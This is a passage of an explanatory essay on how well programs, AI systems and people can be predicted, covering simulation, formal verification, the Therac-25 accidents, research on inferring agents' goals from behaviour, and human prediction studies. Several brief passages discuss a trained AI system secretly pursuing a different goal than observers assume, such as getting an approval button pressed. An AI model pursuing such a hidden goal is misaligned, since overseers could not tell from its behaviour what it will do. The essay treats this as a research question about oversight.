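A forecaster can predict a program by running a copy, but the copy must match the original in everything that affects the output, including chance. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives chance as one reason AI systems are unpredictable. But software usually generates random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and a copy with the same seed will make the same draws. Engineers also have to remove the rounding differences that He and colleagues found on busy servers. If the original will use a new seed, the forecaster can run the copy many times to estimate how likely each answer is.

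Nobody can copy a person this way. Even a nearly perfect copy might soon stop matching the person, because small errors can grow very quickly in physical systems. The research group AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball, whose position becomes about five times more uncertain each time it hits a disk. After 12 bounces the uncertainty has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, so an error the size of an atom has become as large as a disk. Turing noted that in the nervous system, too, a small error in the information about the size of an incoming impulse may make a large difference to the size of the outgoing one. Engineers can copy a program's state exactly because it consists of digits, so there is no initial error to grow.

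A forecaster can use a copy of an agent to predict the original's response only to an input the forecaster already has. Suppose an agent is negotiating a refund with a customer. Running a copy can show how the agent will answer the customer's latest message, but the rest of the conversation depends on what the customer writes next. To predict an hour of the agent's work, the forecaster would also need to predict the customer and any websites and databases the agent uses.

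Simulation can also fail if the system sees the forecast, because the forecast is then an input that the simulated copy didn't have. A system that always does the opposite of what it reads would make every forecast it sees false, just as Contrary makes the checker wrong. People can also read a forecast and do the opposite.

Running a copy also takes about as much computing as running the original, unless there is a shortcut. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, describes a coin that turns over once a minute. If it starts on heads, it will show heads after 100 minutes because 100 is even, so nobody has to follow all the turns. Some processes seem to have no such shortcut, a property the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility. The only way to find out what an irreducible process will do after a million steps is to work through the steps. It is hard to be sure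 that a process is irreducible, since failing to find a shortcut doesn't prove that there isn't one.

Irreducibility is also less of a problem for a forecaster who doesn't need every detail. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules about their neighbours. They found that some irreducible processes were predictable on a large scale. A simpler automaton could reproduce the broad pattern without the small details. The passenger in the self-driving car needs only this kind of broad forecast.

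### Foreseeing the result without the moves

Yampolskiy argues that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, they could make the same decisions and would be just as smart as it is. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

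This proof equates predicting a decision with being able to make it. But a weak chess player with a copy of a strong chess program can predict the program's every move by running the copy, and still be a weak player. Yampolskiy could reply that the player and the copy together play as well as the program. That is true, but then the proof applies only to observers who don't have such help, and developers often do.

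The proof also rules out only perfect prediction. A beginner, for example, can often foresee that a grandmaster will capture an undefended queen. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can beat chance, but suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence between system and observer. His own sources include an exception, since an AI system that is less capable than people overall may still surprise them if it searches among options they find hard to explore.

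Yudkowsky's claim is more useful to a forecaster. An observer who can't predict a capable agent's moves may still be able to predict the result. Suppose Garry Kasparov plays an ordinary grandmaster. A weak player asked to guess either player's next move would pick whatever looked best to them, but could still confidently predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport may not know which way the friend will turn at each junction, but can be fairly sure of getting there. To predict this, the visitor needs to know that the friend wants them to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough.

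Readers objected that this isn't unique to intelligence. In *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, one commenter observed that anyone can predict that about half of many fair coin tosses will be heads without being able to predict each toss. Another reader compared Kasparov to a thermostat set to 20°C, whose owner can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on.

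An agent is more like a thermostat than a series of coin tosses. A thermostat responds to an open window by turning on the heating, and a driver who meets a closed road finds another route. The result is predictable because the system corrects for whatever pushes it off target, whereas later coin tosses don't compensate if the first 50 are all tails. The system doesn't have to be intelligent, but an observer has to know its target to predict the result.

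An observer knows Kasparov's goal because the rules of chess define winning, but may not know a trained network's goal. If the friend secretly wants to drive to the coast, the visitor will see much the same series of unpredictable turns and may not notice the change of destination until it is too late. Knowing the result also helps little in predicting what will happen on the way, since the friend could reach the airport on time by driving through red lights.

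### What behaviour alone can't settle

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how well an observer can use an agent's past behaviour to predict what it will do in a new situation. The observer watches the agent in one environment and sees the situations it faces, what it decides and how well each decision turns out, but can't see inside the agent.

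Bellot and colleagues generously assume that the agent acts as if it had an internal model of cause and effect, and that it always chooses the decision with the highest expected payoff according to that model. The model is a mathematical description that fits the agent's behaviour, and they make no claim about how the agent really works inside. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly describes what each decision would lead to in the environment where the observer watches it. The observer then has to predict the agent's decision after something in the environment changes.

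They call an agent weakly predictable in the new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. The observer can rule out a decision if no internal model that fits the observations would make it the best choice. Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous decisions.

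Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, and the AI can't see which type a patient is. Two types have blood pressure at level 1, where A works for one type and B works for both. The other three have blood pressure at level 0, where A works for one type and B works for a different one. Overall, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the AI prefers B.

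Now suppose that doctors want to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that moves everybody to level 1. The training data show how the treatments work for the two types that were already at that level. They don't show what happens to the three types that the drug moves there. In one possible internal model, A works for none of those three types and B works for two. In another, A works for all three and B for none. Both models fit the training data perfectly, but they lead to opposite decisions:

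| Situation | A works for | B works for | AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, either model | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the drug, first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the drug, second model | 80% | 40% | A |

More data from the same environment wouldn't help, because the two models agree about everything that happens there.

The observer can still put limits on the AI's preference. The two familiar types make up 40% of patients. Measured as shares of all patients, A works for 20% in these types and B for 40%, which gives B a lead of 20 percentage points. For the other 60%, it could be that only A works or that only B works, so B's overall advantage with the drug lies between −40 and +80 points. That range includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

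It would be different if most patients had been at level 1 from the start. Suppose 90 out of 100 were, and B worked for 20 more of them than A. Even if A worked and B failed for all of the other ten, B would be ahead by ten, and the observer could rule out A. Such a forecast is therefore safer when the new situation was already common in training. Bellot and colleagues also show that watching an agent in several environments can narrow the range further.

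Bellot and colleagues prove that, whatever the observer has seen before, it can't rule out any decision if it and the agent know only that something has changed, and not how. For example, the medical AI might be told only that patients at a new hospital differ in blood pressure.

The range also widens if the AI pursues something slightly different from what the observer measures. Suppose that when the medical test shows a healthy patient, the patient is also healthy by the AI's own standard at least 90% of the time. B's worst possible disadvantage then grows from 40 points to 64. If there is no known connection between the test and the AI's standard, past behaviour provides no information about the AI's choice under the drug. This is the case in Marks's thumbs-up button example, where an observer can't tell whether a model is trying to make people happy or to get the button pressed.

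Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone can't show whether an agent intends to be fair to a person. Fair here means that the agent would expect the same result if that person belonged to another group.

These theorems describe what an observer can guarantee when any internal model that fits the data, however strange, could be the true one. Training may make some models much more likely than others, so a forecaster who assumes the most natural one may often be right. Only measured forecasts of real AI systems can show how often. The theorems apply to any agent that fits the assumptions, including a person whom others can observe only from the outside.

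But engineers can look inside an AI system, and they have reason to when its behavior doesn't reveal what it has learned. An AI would behave identically in training whichever of the two medical models it had learned, so only its internals could show which one it had. Someone who could identify the model would know what the AI would choose for patients on the drug. Bellot and colleagues show that even partial knowledge of which variables influence which can narrow the range of possible preferences.

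Engineers could instead test the AI on simulated patients who take the drug. That would answer the question more directly, but somebody would have to think of the drug first. Reading the AI's internal model could help with changes that nobody thought to test, but only if the network contained something like such a model and researchers could find it.

### How many trials it takes

If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, and n is large, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A system that fails with probability p passes all n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 1,000 clean trials, this gives the earlier limit of 0.3%.

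Showing that a system fails less than once in a million cases therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it takes about 4.7 million. Even that failure rate may be too high, because a system that handles ten million requests a day could meet the standard and still fail ten times a day.

Copying makes such tests feasible for software. If each trial takes a minute, 1,000 copies can finish three million trials in 50 hours. A person who did one trial a minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need 25 years, and would change a good deal in that time. The result for one copy also applies to every identical copy, whereas one doctor's results are weak evidence about another's. But identical copies share faults, so an input that makes one fail will generally make them all fail.

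The trials have to be independent and typical of real use. Running a deterministic model three million times on the same prompt amounts to one trial, and running it on three million slightly reworded versions may add little evidence. Testers need to sample at random from the cases the system will handle in use, which they may not know before its release. If developers retrain the system afterwards, the old trials no longer directly support the bound.

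A perfect test record can be misleading if conditions change. Suppose a system always fails on one rare kind of message, which makes up one in ten million of the test cases. There is a 74% chance that three million trials will include none of these messages. If they become one in a hundred after release, perhaps because users have discovered what they do, the system will fail 1% of the time, which is 10,000 times the one-in-a-million limit that the test seemed to establish.

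Testers can allow for changes whose size they know. If no kind of case becomes more than ten times as common as it was in the test, the failure rate can't rise more than tenfold, so the limit becomes 30/n. But they can't make that adjustment for a kind of case that the test could never have included, because its probability in the test was zero, and any multiple of zero is still zero.

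## What large hand-written programs show about understanding one's own designs

Engineers who write a program by hand chose every instruction in it, so they can use more than test results to predict its behavior. They can usually say what a short program will do in cases they have never tried, but they often can't do this for a large one, so designing a program isn't enough to understand it. By the mid-1980s, software engineers had a good idea why large programs were hard to predict.

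### States and interactions

In June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel that advised the US government on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), the set of essays he submitted with his resignation, begins by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. An amplifier follows continuous equations, so a small change in its input causes a correspondingly small change in its output, and an engineer who tests it at several settings learns a lot about the settings in between. But changing one character in a program's input can send the program into code that no test has reached.

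Testing every state would make up for this, but there are too many. A program's state is everything its memory holds at one moment, and a single kilobyte of memory can hold about 10^2,466 different patterns. Most of them never occur, but programmers can't easily tell which ones will. Computer chips also have a great many states, but Parnas points out that manufacturers build them from many copies of small circuits and can test one such circuit completely. Brooks (1986) explains in *No Silver Bullet* that programs contain little repetition because programmers who notice two similar parts merge them into one.

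The parts of a program also affect one another. Ten parts form 45 pairs that might interact badly, and a hundred parts form 4,950. Brooks argues that complexity grows much faster than size, and that a lot of it is arbitrary. Payroll software, for example, has to follow whatever rules tax offices, banks and unions happen to have made, and its programmers can't hope to find a simple law behind them, as a physicist can with complicated observations. Programmers also can't see the whole program at once, as an architect can with a floor plan. They need separate diagrams for the order of events, the movement of data and the timing, and Brooks doubts that anyone can get an overall view by combining them.

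According to Parnas, programmers cope by trial and error. They test and correct a program, release it once they are finding new errors slowly enough to satisfy management, and keep correcting it in use. Parnas had heard of programmers who flew to Navy ships by helicopter to make repairs, and of debugging notes on the walls of army trucks in Vietnam. Trial and error would not work for missile defence, because nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before a nuclear war, the war would be over too quickly for repairs, and the enemy would choose the decoys. Parnas concluded that nobody could ever be confident that the system would work. This conclusion is about what people could predict, so it would hold even if the system would have worked.

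*Computing for SDI* (1985), a note in the files of the computer scientist John McCarthy, objects that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. This is correct, since Rice's theorem leaves room for proofs about particular programs. But Parnas was writing about what engineers could do in practice. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. The missile system would be far larger, and nobody could write down exactly what it had to do.

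### Knowledge that leaves with the programmers

Even when programmers understand a program, their successors may not. Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argues that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' minds rather than the program's text. Programmers who have the theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world and why they wrote it that way, and can see how a change would fit in.

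In one of Naur's two cases, a second team wanted to extend a compiler to a slightly larger programming language. The team had the full program text, long written discussions of the design and access to the original programmers. But several times it proposed additions that ignored the compiler's existing structure and would have ruined it. The original programmers saw the problem at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original programmers' help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but so many additions had piled up around it that it was no longer useful.

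The other case is a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored factories. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it for years and relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated program. They couldn't think of any further documentation that would help. Programmers at the factories had the documentation and full guidance, but regularly got stuck on problems that the first group could easily solve.

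Naur calls a program dead once the team that holds its theory has broken up, even if the program still runs, and says that nobody can rebuild a theory from documents alone. His two cases, which come from his own experience or that of acquaintances, can't establish anything that strong. They do show that a company can own every line of a program and still lack its designers' understanding of it.

### The Therac-25

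The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it is known to have given massive overdoses to six people, some of whom died. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) found that one person had written its software over several years, reusing parts from older machines and leaving very little documentation. The programmer left the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, in 1986. In a later lawsuit, none of the company's employees who testified could describe the programmer's education or experience.

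The machine could treat a patient with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needs a much stronger electron beam, because the beam has to hit a metal target that turns it into X-rays. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam's path. Patients were in danger if the software prepared the beam for X-rays while the turntable was in position for electrons.

This happened at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, on March 21, 1986. The operator meant to type "e" for electrons but typed "x", a common slip because most patients had X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within about eight seconds. Meanwhile, the software did the following:

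1. When the cursor first reached the bottom line, the keyboard routine recorded that the operator had finished entering data.
2. The set-up routine read "x", loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began to adjust a set of magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. The operator changed "x" to "e". A separate routine, running at the same time, read the new letter and moved the turntable to the electron position.
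4. The set-up routine should have noticed the change and started again. It called a delay routine several times while it adjusted the magnets, and the delay routine looked for changes only while a certain marker was on. But the delay routine switched that marker off at the end of its first run, so it missed every later change.
5. Once the magnets were ready, the set-up routine checked whether the operator had finished. The record showed only that the cursor had once reached the bottom line, so the routine moved on with the X-ray settings.

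The screen read "beam ready", and the operator started the treatment. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". The beam had overwhelmed the machine's radiation detectors, so the machine reported too small a dose. The operator was used to harmless stoppages and pressed the key to continue. The doctor had prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that the patient received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months after the treatment. On April 11 the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died three weeks later.

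Leveson and Turner print a simplified version of the three routines in about 30 lines. A programmer could read each routine in a minute or two. The fault came from the timing between the routines and from a record that indicated something slightly different from what the set-up routine needed.

AECL had told users that it had tested the software for 2,700 hours. Its quality assurance manager later explained that this meant 2,700 hours of use. AECL had mostly tested the whole machine, with little testing of individual routines. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients in two years before the first accident. The fault occurred only if the operator made a particular correction at a speed that came with long practice. After the first Tyler accident, AECL's engineers ran the machine for a day without seeing Malfunction 54, and one of them reportedly told the clinic that an overdose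 was impossible. After the second, the clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce the fault at will. An AECL engineer who tried to repeat it failed until Hager explained that speed mattered.

The same fault had been in an older machine, the Therac-20. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, fuses on a Therac-20 blew as often as three times a week whenever new students arrived, then stopped blowing for months. The school's physicist, Frank Borger, traced the blown fuses to the students' unusual ways of editing. Nobody was hurt, because the Therac-20 had separate protective circuits that kept the beam off. AECL had left such circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied mainly on software.

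The 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, ignored programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It assigned the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ without justification. If that meant one failure in 100 billion treatments, testing alone would have required about 300 billion treatments without a failure to support it.

A second fault caused an overdose at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program kept a number that was supposed to be zero only when the turntable was ready. While waiting for the turntable, the program added one to this number on each pass through a loop. The number was stored in a single byte, which can't hold anything above 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped its check of the turntable. The operator happened to press the "set" button at that moment. Investigators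 couldn't reproduce the accident, and AECL found the fault only when it examined the software. AECL repaired it by setting the number to a constant nonzero value instead of adding one.

Hager found the conditions for the Tyler accidents by pressing keys, without looking at the program. The Yakima fault was so hard to trigger that somebody had to look at the program to find it. Both explanations were complete once found, but they came too late to prevent the accidents.

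Leveson and Turner don't think finding the two faults made the machine safe, since "there is always another software bug". They blame a design in which one software error could cause an accident. AECL eventually added circuits that could cut off the beam independently of the software. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration wrote that nobody could be certain of having found every dangerous error in the program, but was confident that the new safeguards would prevent catastrophic results even if some remained.

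### An operating-system kernel with a proof

The Therac-25 is an example of poor engineering, and careful engineers can do far better. In formal verification, they write a specification of exactly what a program should do, then prove mathematically that the program does it. A computer checks every step of the proof. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) applied this method to a complete kernel, the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware.

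The seL4 kernel is small, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language. Designing and programming it took a little over two person-years. The proof took about 20, including nine spent on tools and methods that others could reuse. It runs to 200,000 lines, which Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* compares to a stack of paper half a metre high. The proof covers 7,500 of the lines of C, with about 27 lines of proof for each.

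Klein and colleagues wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do whenever a program makes a request or a device interrupts it. They also wrote a more detailed version that includes the kernel's data structures. They proved that the C code never does anything the detailed version rules out, and that the detailed version never does anything the abstract one rules out, so the C code always keeps to the abstract specification. The proof covers every request from other programs, including malicious ones. It shows that the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, and that no request can take it over by overflowing its memory.

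Most of the work on the first of these two proofs went into invariants, statements that must stay true whatever the kernel does. For example, if one object in the kernel's memory refers to another, there must be a way to trace the link back, so that the kernel can remove every reference to an object before deleting it. The team proved more than 150 invariants. Together they are a written explanation of why much of the design works, which is part of what Naur thought could exist only in programmers' minds.

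Klein and colleagues also designed the seL4 kernel so that they could prove things about it. The Tyler fault arose because several routines took turns running and could change shared data while another was halfway through its work. seL4 runs on one processor and mostly ignores interruptions while it works, so other code can rarely change its data partway through a task. It was still nearly as fast as comparable kernels.

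Testing and student projects found 16 faults in the C code before work on its proof began in earnest. The proof uncovered another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but a lot of them could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

Klein and colleagues write that "we can predict precisely how the kernel will behave in every possible situation". In 2009 this depended on assuming that the hardware, the compiler, the assembly code and the 1,200 lines that start the kernel were correct. Later work removed some of these assumptions. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe a proof that the machine instructions correctly carry out the C code, and another that the kernel enforces its rules about which resources each program may use. The proofs also have to be updated when the kernel changes. When the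 team added interrupts and a new way of managing memory, proving the kernel correct again took one and a half to two person-years.

### Meeting a specification and doing what people want

A proof shows only that a program matches its specification. Suppose engineers prove that a radiation machine always delivers the dose on the screen. If an operator types 1,800 instead of 180, the machine will still burn the patient, and the proof will still be correct. The engineers could add a maximum dose to the specification, but somebody has to think of it and choose the number.

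Brooks considered writing the specification the hardest part of building software, and thought customers couldn't say exactly what they wanted until they had tried some versions. Accident records support this. Most computer-related accidents that Leveson and Turner knew of came from mistakes in the requirements, such as omitting a situation nobody had considered. They note that the Therac-25 was unusual because its accidents involved coding errors.

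Klein and colleagues accept that a kernel proved to match its specification shares any faults in that specification. But they argue that the specification is easier to check than the C code, because it uses simpler ideas and is about a third as long when both are written in the same notation. Engineers can also prove that the specification has properties users care about, such as keeping one program out of another's files. This narrows the gap between what is specified and what users want a good deal for a kernel, whose job people can describe precisely, but it would have done little for missile defence.

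### Software that AI can read and check

Most software still has no such proof, because proofs take too much human effort. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, writes that companies rarely use verified code in production for this reason, but that language models can speed up the work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) also identifies human effort as the obstacle, and says AI is starting to remove it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects verification to become a normal part of software engineering as a result. Language models suit this task well because the checker rejects any faulty step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof.

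AI can greatly reduce the time it takes to write a formal proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that in 2026 its model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. In 2024, mathematicians had begun a multi-year project to do the same. At that speed, proofs about programs much larger than seL4 look feasible. But Fermat's last theorem fits on one line and everyone agrees on what it means, whereas the specification of an airline's booking system might run to thousands of pages and still leave something out.

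AI is also making finished programs readable. Hobbyists now use it to rebuild the source code of commercial video games, which used to take teams of volunteers years. The job suits AI agents because they can propose some source code, compile it, automatically compare the result with the original game and try again.

This weakens the comparison between a neural network and a huge compiled program that engineers would find nearly opaque, because such programs are becoming easier to read. It also counts against the stronger version of Naur's claim, though less than it might seem, because a perfect match shows only that the rebuilt code does the same thing as the original, not that its names and comments are right or why the first programmers chose that design.

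AI has also found faults in programs whose source code has always been public. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* reports that Mozilla used AI models to find and fix 423 security faults in its Firefox browser in a month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois works on formal verification and has an interest in making patches look inadequate. Still, people seem to have missed many faults despite years of reading the code.

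The view that nobody can understand intricate software was therefore partly a judgement about how much code people could practically read. AI has greatly reduced the effort of reading code, and Parnas's limit of 500 lines is long out of date. But an audit that finds hundreds of faults can still miss others. And if an AI system writes a proof that no person reads, engineers can rely on the conclusion without understanding the program any better.

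### Why trained networks are different

These methods apply fully to the ordinary software around a neural network, including the code that does its arithmetic and the kernel that limits which files an AI agent can open. They don't apply directly to the network's weights, because a proof needs a specification and nobody has written one for a helpful answer or a fair summary. Researchers can prove narrow statements about a network, such as that no tiny change to a certain photograph will change how the network labels it, but these cover very little of what people want from a chatbot.

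Decompilation doesn't transfer to neural networks either. Decompiling a game means rebuilding the source code that programmers wrote, but a network's weights came from training, so they have no source code to rebuild.

The internal arithmetic of neural networks is mostly continuous, a property Parnas found lacking in software. In principle, a small enough change in the input changes the scores only slightly. But the scores can change very steeply, and the system finally has to pick one label or one word. This is how a few small rectangles on a stop sign could lead the network described earlier to classify it as a speed limit sign.

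The programs Naur called dead once had programmers who could explain them. No one has ever had a comparable theory of a large network's weights, so researchers who want one have to build it by studying the weights themselves.

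## How well human behaviour can be predicted

People predict one another's behaviour all the time without a complete theory of the human brain. A driver assumes that oncoming cars will keep to their side of the road, and a shopkeeper assumes that customers will pay. Comparisons between AI systems and people often take this success for granted. Researchers have measured how well they can predict where people go, how their lives turn out over several years, what they choose in experiments and how they answer surveys. The results range from very good to barely better than guessing.

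### Where people will be in the next hour

Phone companies record which tower handles each call. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2010) used three months of these records to work out how well anyone could predict a person's location from hour to hour. A tower covered about three square kilometres on average. The researchers chose 50,000 people who averaged at least one call every two hours, then dropped the 5,000 with the largest gaps in their records. A typical person's location was still missing for about 70% of hours, so they estimated what complete records would show. They checked this method on 100 people whose location they had for every hour.

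They measured the uncertainty in each person's movements as entropy, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among 64 equally likely places has six. A typical person who moved at random among their usual places would have about six bits of uncertainty each hour. But people visit some places far more than others, and in a regular order. Accounting for these patterns reduces the uncertainty to about 0.8 bits, slightly less than that of a coin toss.

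A result called Fano's inequality converts entropy into the highest share of hours, P, in which any method could name the right place. For a person with entropy S who moves among N places, the limit satisfies

S = H(P) + (1 − P) log₂(N − 1)

Here H(P) is the uncertainty about whether the forecast will be right, and the other term is the uncertainty about where the person is when it is wrong. If N is 64 and P is 0.93, the two terms are about 0.37 and 0.42, which add up to roughly the measured 0.8. The limit on forecast accuracy for a typical person is therefore about 93%.

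The 93% figure is an upper limit on how accurately people's movements could be predicted, not an accuracy that was measured. When Song and colleagues simply guessed the place where a person had most often been at that hour of the week, they were right about 70% of the time. Accuracy was highest at night, at about 90%, and lowest around lunchtime and in the early evening. People who regularly covered hundreds of kilometres had about the same upper limit as people who stayed within ten kilometres.

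This is case-level prediction, but of an easy kind. *From A to B* (2016), which uses GPS traces from 604 people, points out that predictability limits above 90% come from studies of where someone will be in the next interval of time. People mostly stay where they are from one hour to the next. A forecaster will usually be right that a sleeping person will still be at home in an hour, but may have no idea where that person will go on Saturday afternoon.

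### What will become of a child

In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families when a child was 15 (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). The outcomes were the child's school grades and perseverance, eviction, material hardship, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. The teams had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, from interviews, tests and home visits between the child's birth and age nine. They could train their models on the outcomes for half the families, and the organisers scored their predictions for families whose outcomes they hadn't seen.

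The organisers scored forecasts using R², which compares a forecaster's squared errors with those from predicting the average for everyone. Perfect forecasts score 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even a score of 0.2 means a typical error only about 11% smaller than from predicting the average, because the square root of 0.8 is about 0.89. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, plus an earlier measurement of the outcome or something close to it.

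The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. They mostly failed on the same families, so the errors are hard to attribute to any one method. By then, researchers had published more than 750 journal articles based on the same study. Salganik and colleagues suggest that social scientists may understand these lives poorly, or in a way that doesn't allow prediction. A third possibility is that their theories are right but don't explain why lives are hard to predict.

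For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the forecasts of grades were wrong. A girl they call Bella had a happy childhood, but after the last survey the teams could use, her father died and her mother became depressed. Bella struggled at school and eventually dropped out. The best model predicted an average grade of 3.15 out of 4 for a boy they call Charles, but he got 1.75. That term he was attending an online school from the basement and often played video games there. His mother ordered him back upstairs, and his grades recovered. Another child, Hennessey, had told interviewers at nine that she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the lowest of four possible answers, so her response couldn't show that the two fought physically or that her mother sometimes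 called the police.

Lundberg and colleagues separate "learning error", which a better method or more training data could remove, from "irreducible error", which comes from differences among children with identical records. The second kind is irreducible only with the chosen data. Somebody who knew about the basement could have made a better forecast for Charles, just as a driver who checks the fog can make a better forecast for car B. But the interviews didn't reveal a short list of questions that would have greatly improved the forecasts for everyone. The stories also need some caution, because people can find a reason for almost any grade afterwards, and other children lose a father and keep their grades.

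Most of the study's other outcomes were also hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset...*, used the study to predict 484 outcomes and trained up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen models did no better than predicting the average. The median improvement over a model with a single variable was 0.01. Some outcomes were much more predictable, including the child's height (R² of 0.62) and household income (0.53). A model using only the child's sex and height at age nine matched the best model of height. These outcomes change slowly or follow a regular course, and surprises like those in Bella's life affect them less.

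### Who will have a baby

Human behaviour has remained hard to predict even with larger datasets. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a challenge in which 147 researchers used data up to the end of 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. All of them could use a survey of 1,382 people, and a smaller group also used government registers covering about six million.

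The best model based on the survey identified 66% of the people who went on to have a child, and 91% of those it predicted would have a child did. For the best model based on the registers, these figures were 64% and 55%. The F1 score, which combines the two percentages into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.76 for the survey model and 0.59 for the register model. Births were more common in the survey sample, which explains part of the gap, but the register model still didn't do better after adjusting for that.

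The survey's great advantage was that it asked people whether and when they intended to have children. A model that used only this answer scored 0.64, and 62% of the teams' survey models scored no higher. So a forecaster who can ask people about their plans may need to know little else about them.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the remaining error was due to chance. In their simulation, age, relationship and intentions affected whether people had a child, but so did chance, through conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure. Even under these simplified conditions, the best possible score for the survey was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births came from contraceptive failure. The real models scored well below that. Better data might help, but chance would still prevent perfect forecasts.

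New methods may improve predictions somewhat. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes a language model, adapted to life histories, that outperforms traditional models across 18 tasks, with data from about 65,000 people. But in the Dutch challenge, a language model and a network trained on life histories each scored 0.57 on the register data, just below a more established method.

### One choice at a time

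People's choices are easier to predict in psychology experiments, because participants choose among a few options many times and the forecaster can see their earlier choices. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a model built with data from 160 such experiments. The researchers wrote out the experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people. They then retrained a large Llama language model on this text, leaving out a tenth of the participants for their main test.

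On average, Centaur assigned a probability of about 64% to the option the person chose, compared with about 57% for psychologists' specialised models and 56% for Llama before the extra training. (These are geometric means, calculated from average log scores of 0.44, 0.56 and 0.58.) Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments compared. It also did better when Binz and colleagues changed the story around a familiar game from spaceships to magic carpets, or added a third option to a game that usually had two.

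Critics question whether Centaur predicts people's choices by understanding the tasks. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for four experiments with an instruction to press J every time. A person who followed it would press only J, but Centaur still predicted the choices of people who had received the real instructions, and did so better than the specialised models. It did best with the real instructions, so it doesn't ignore them completely. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, trace much of its advantage to patterns in people's earlier choices.

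Such a shortcut may be good enough for a forecaster, since people's habits are useful evidence, but it can fail when conditions change. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta et al., 2025) gives the example of a game with two slot machines, one of which pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 50 rounds, the payout rates swap. People notice within several rounds and change machines. A forecaster who always predicts that the player will repeat their last choice will be right in most rounds, but a player who followed that rule would never change machines.

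Namazova and colleagues found a milder version of this fault in Centaur. They tested it on simulated players that followed a standard model of learning, and it predicted the next choice well when given a player's actual history. When Centaur had to play by itself, its choices often shifted only weakly between machines after the swap, and in some runs they didn't shift at all. In another game, people explore more when they have more rounds left, but Centaur playing alone didn't. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur earned about as many points as people in the same game and explored to a similar degree, so how human it looks depends on which statistic researchers check.

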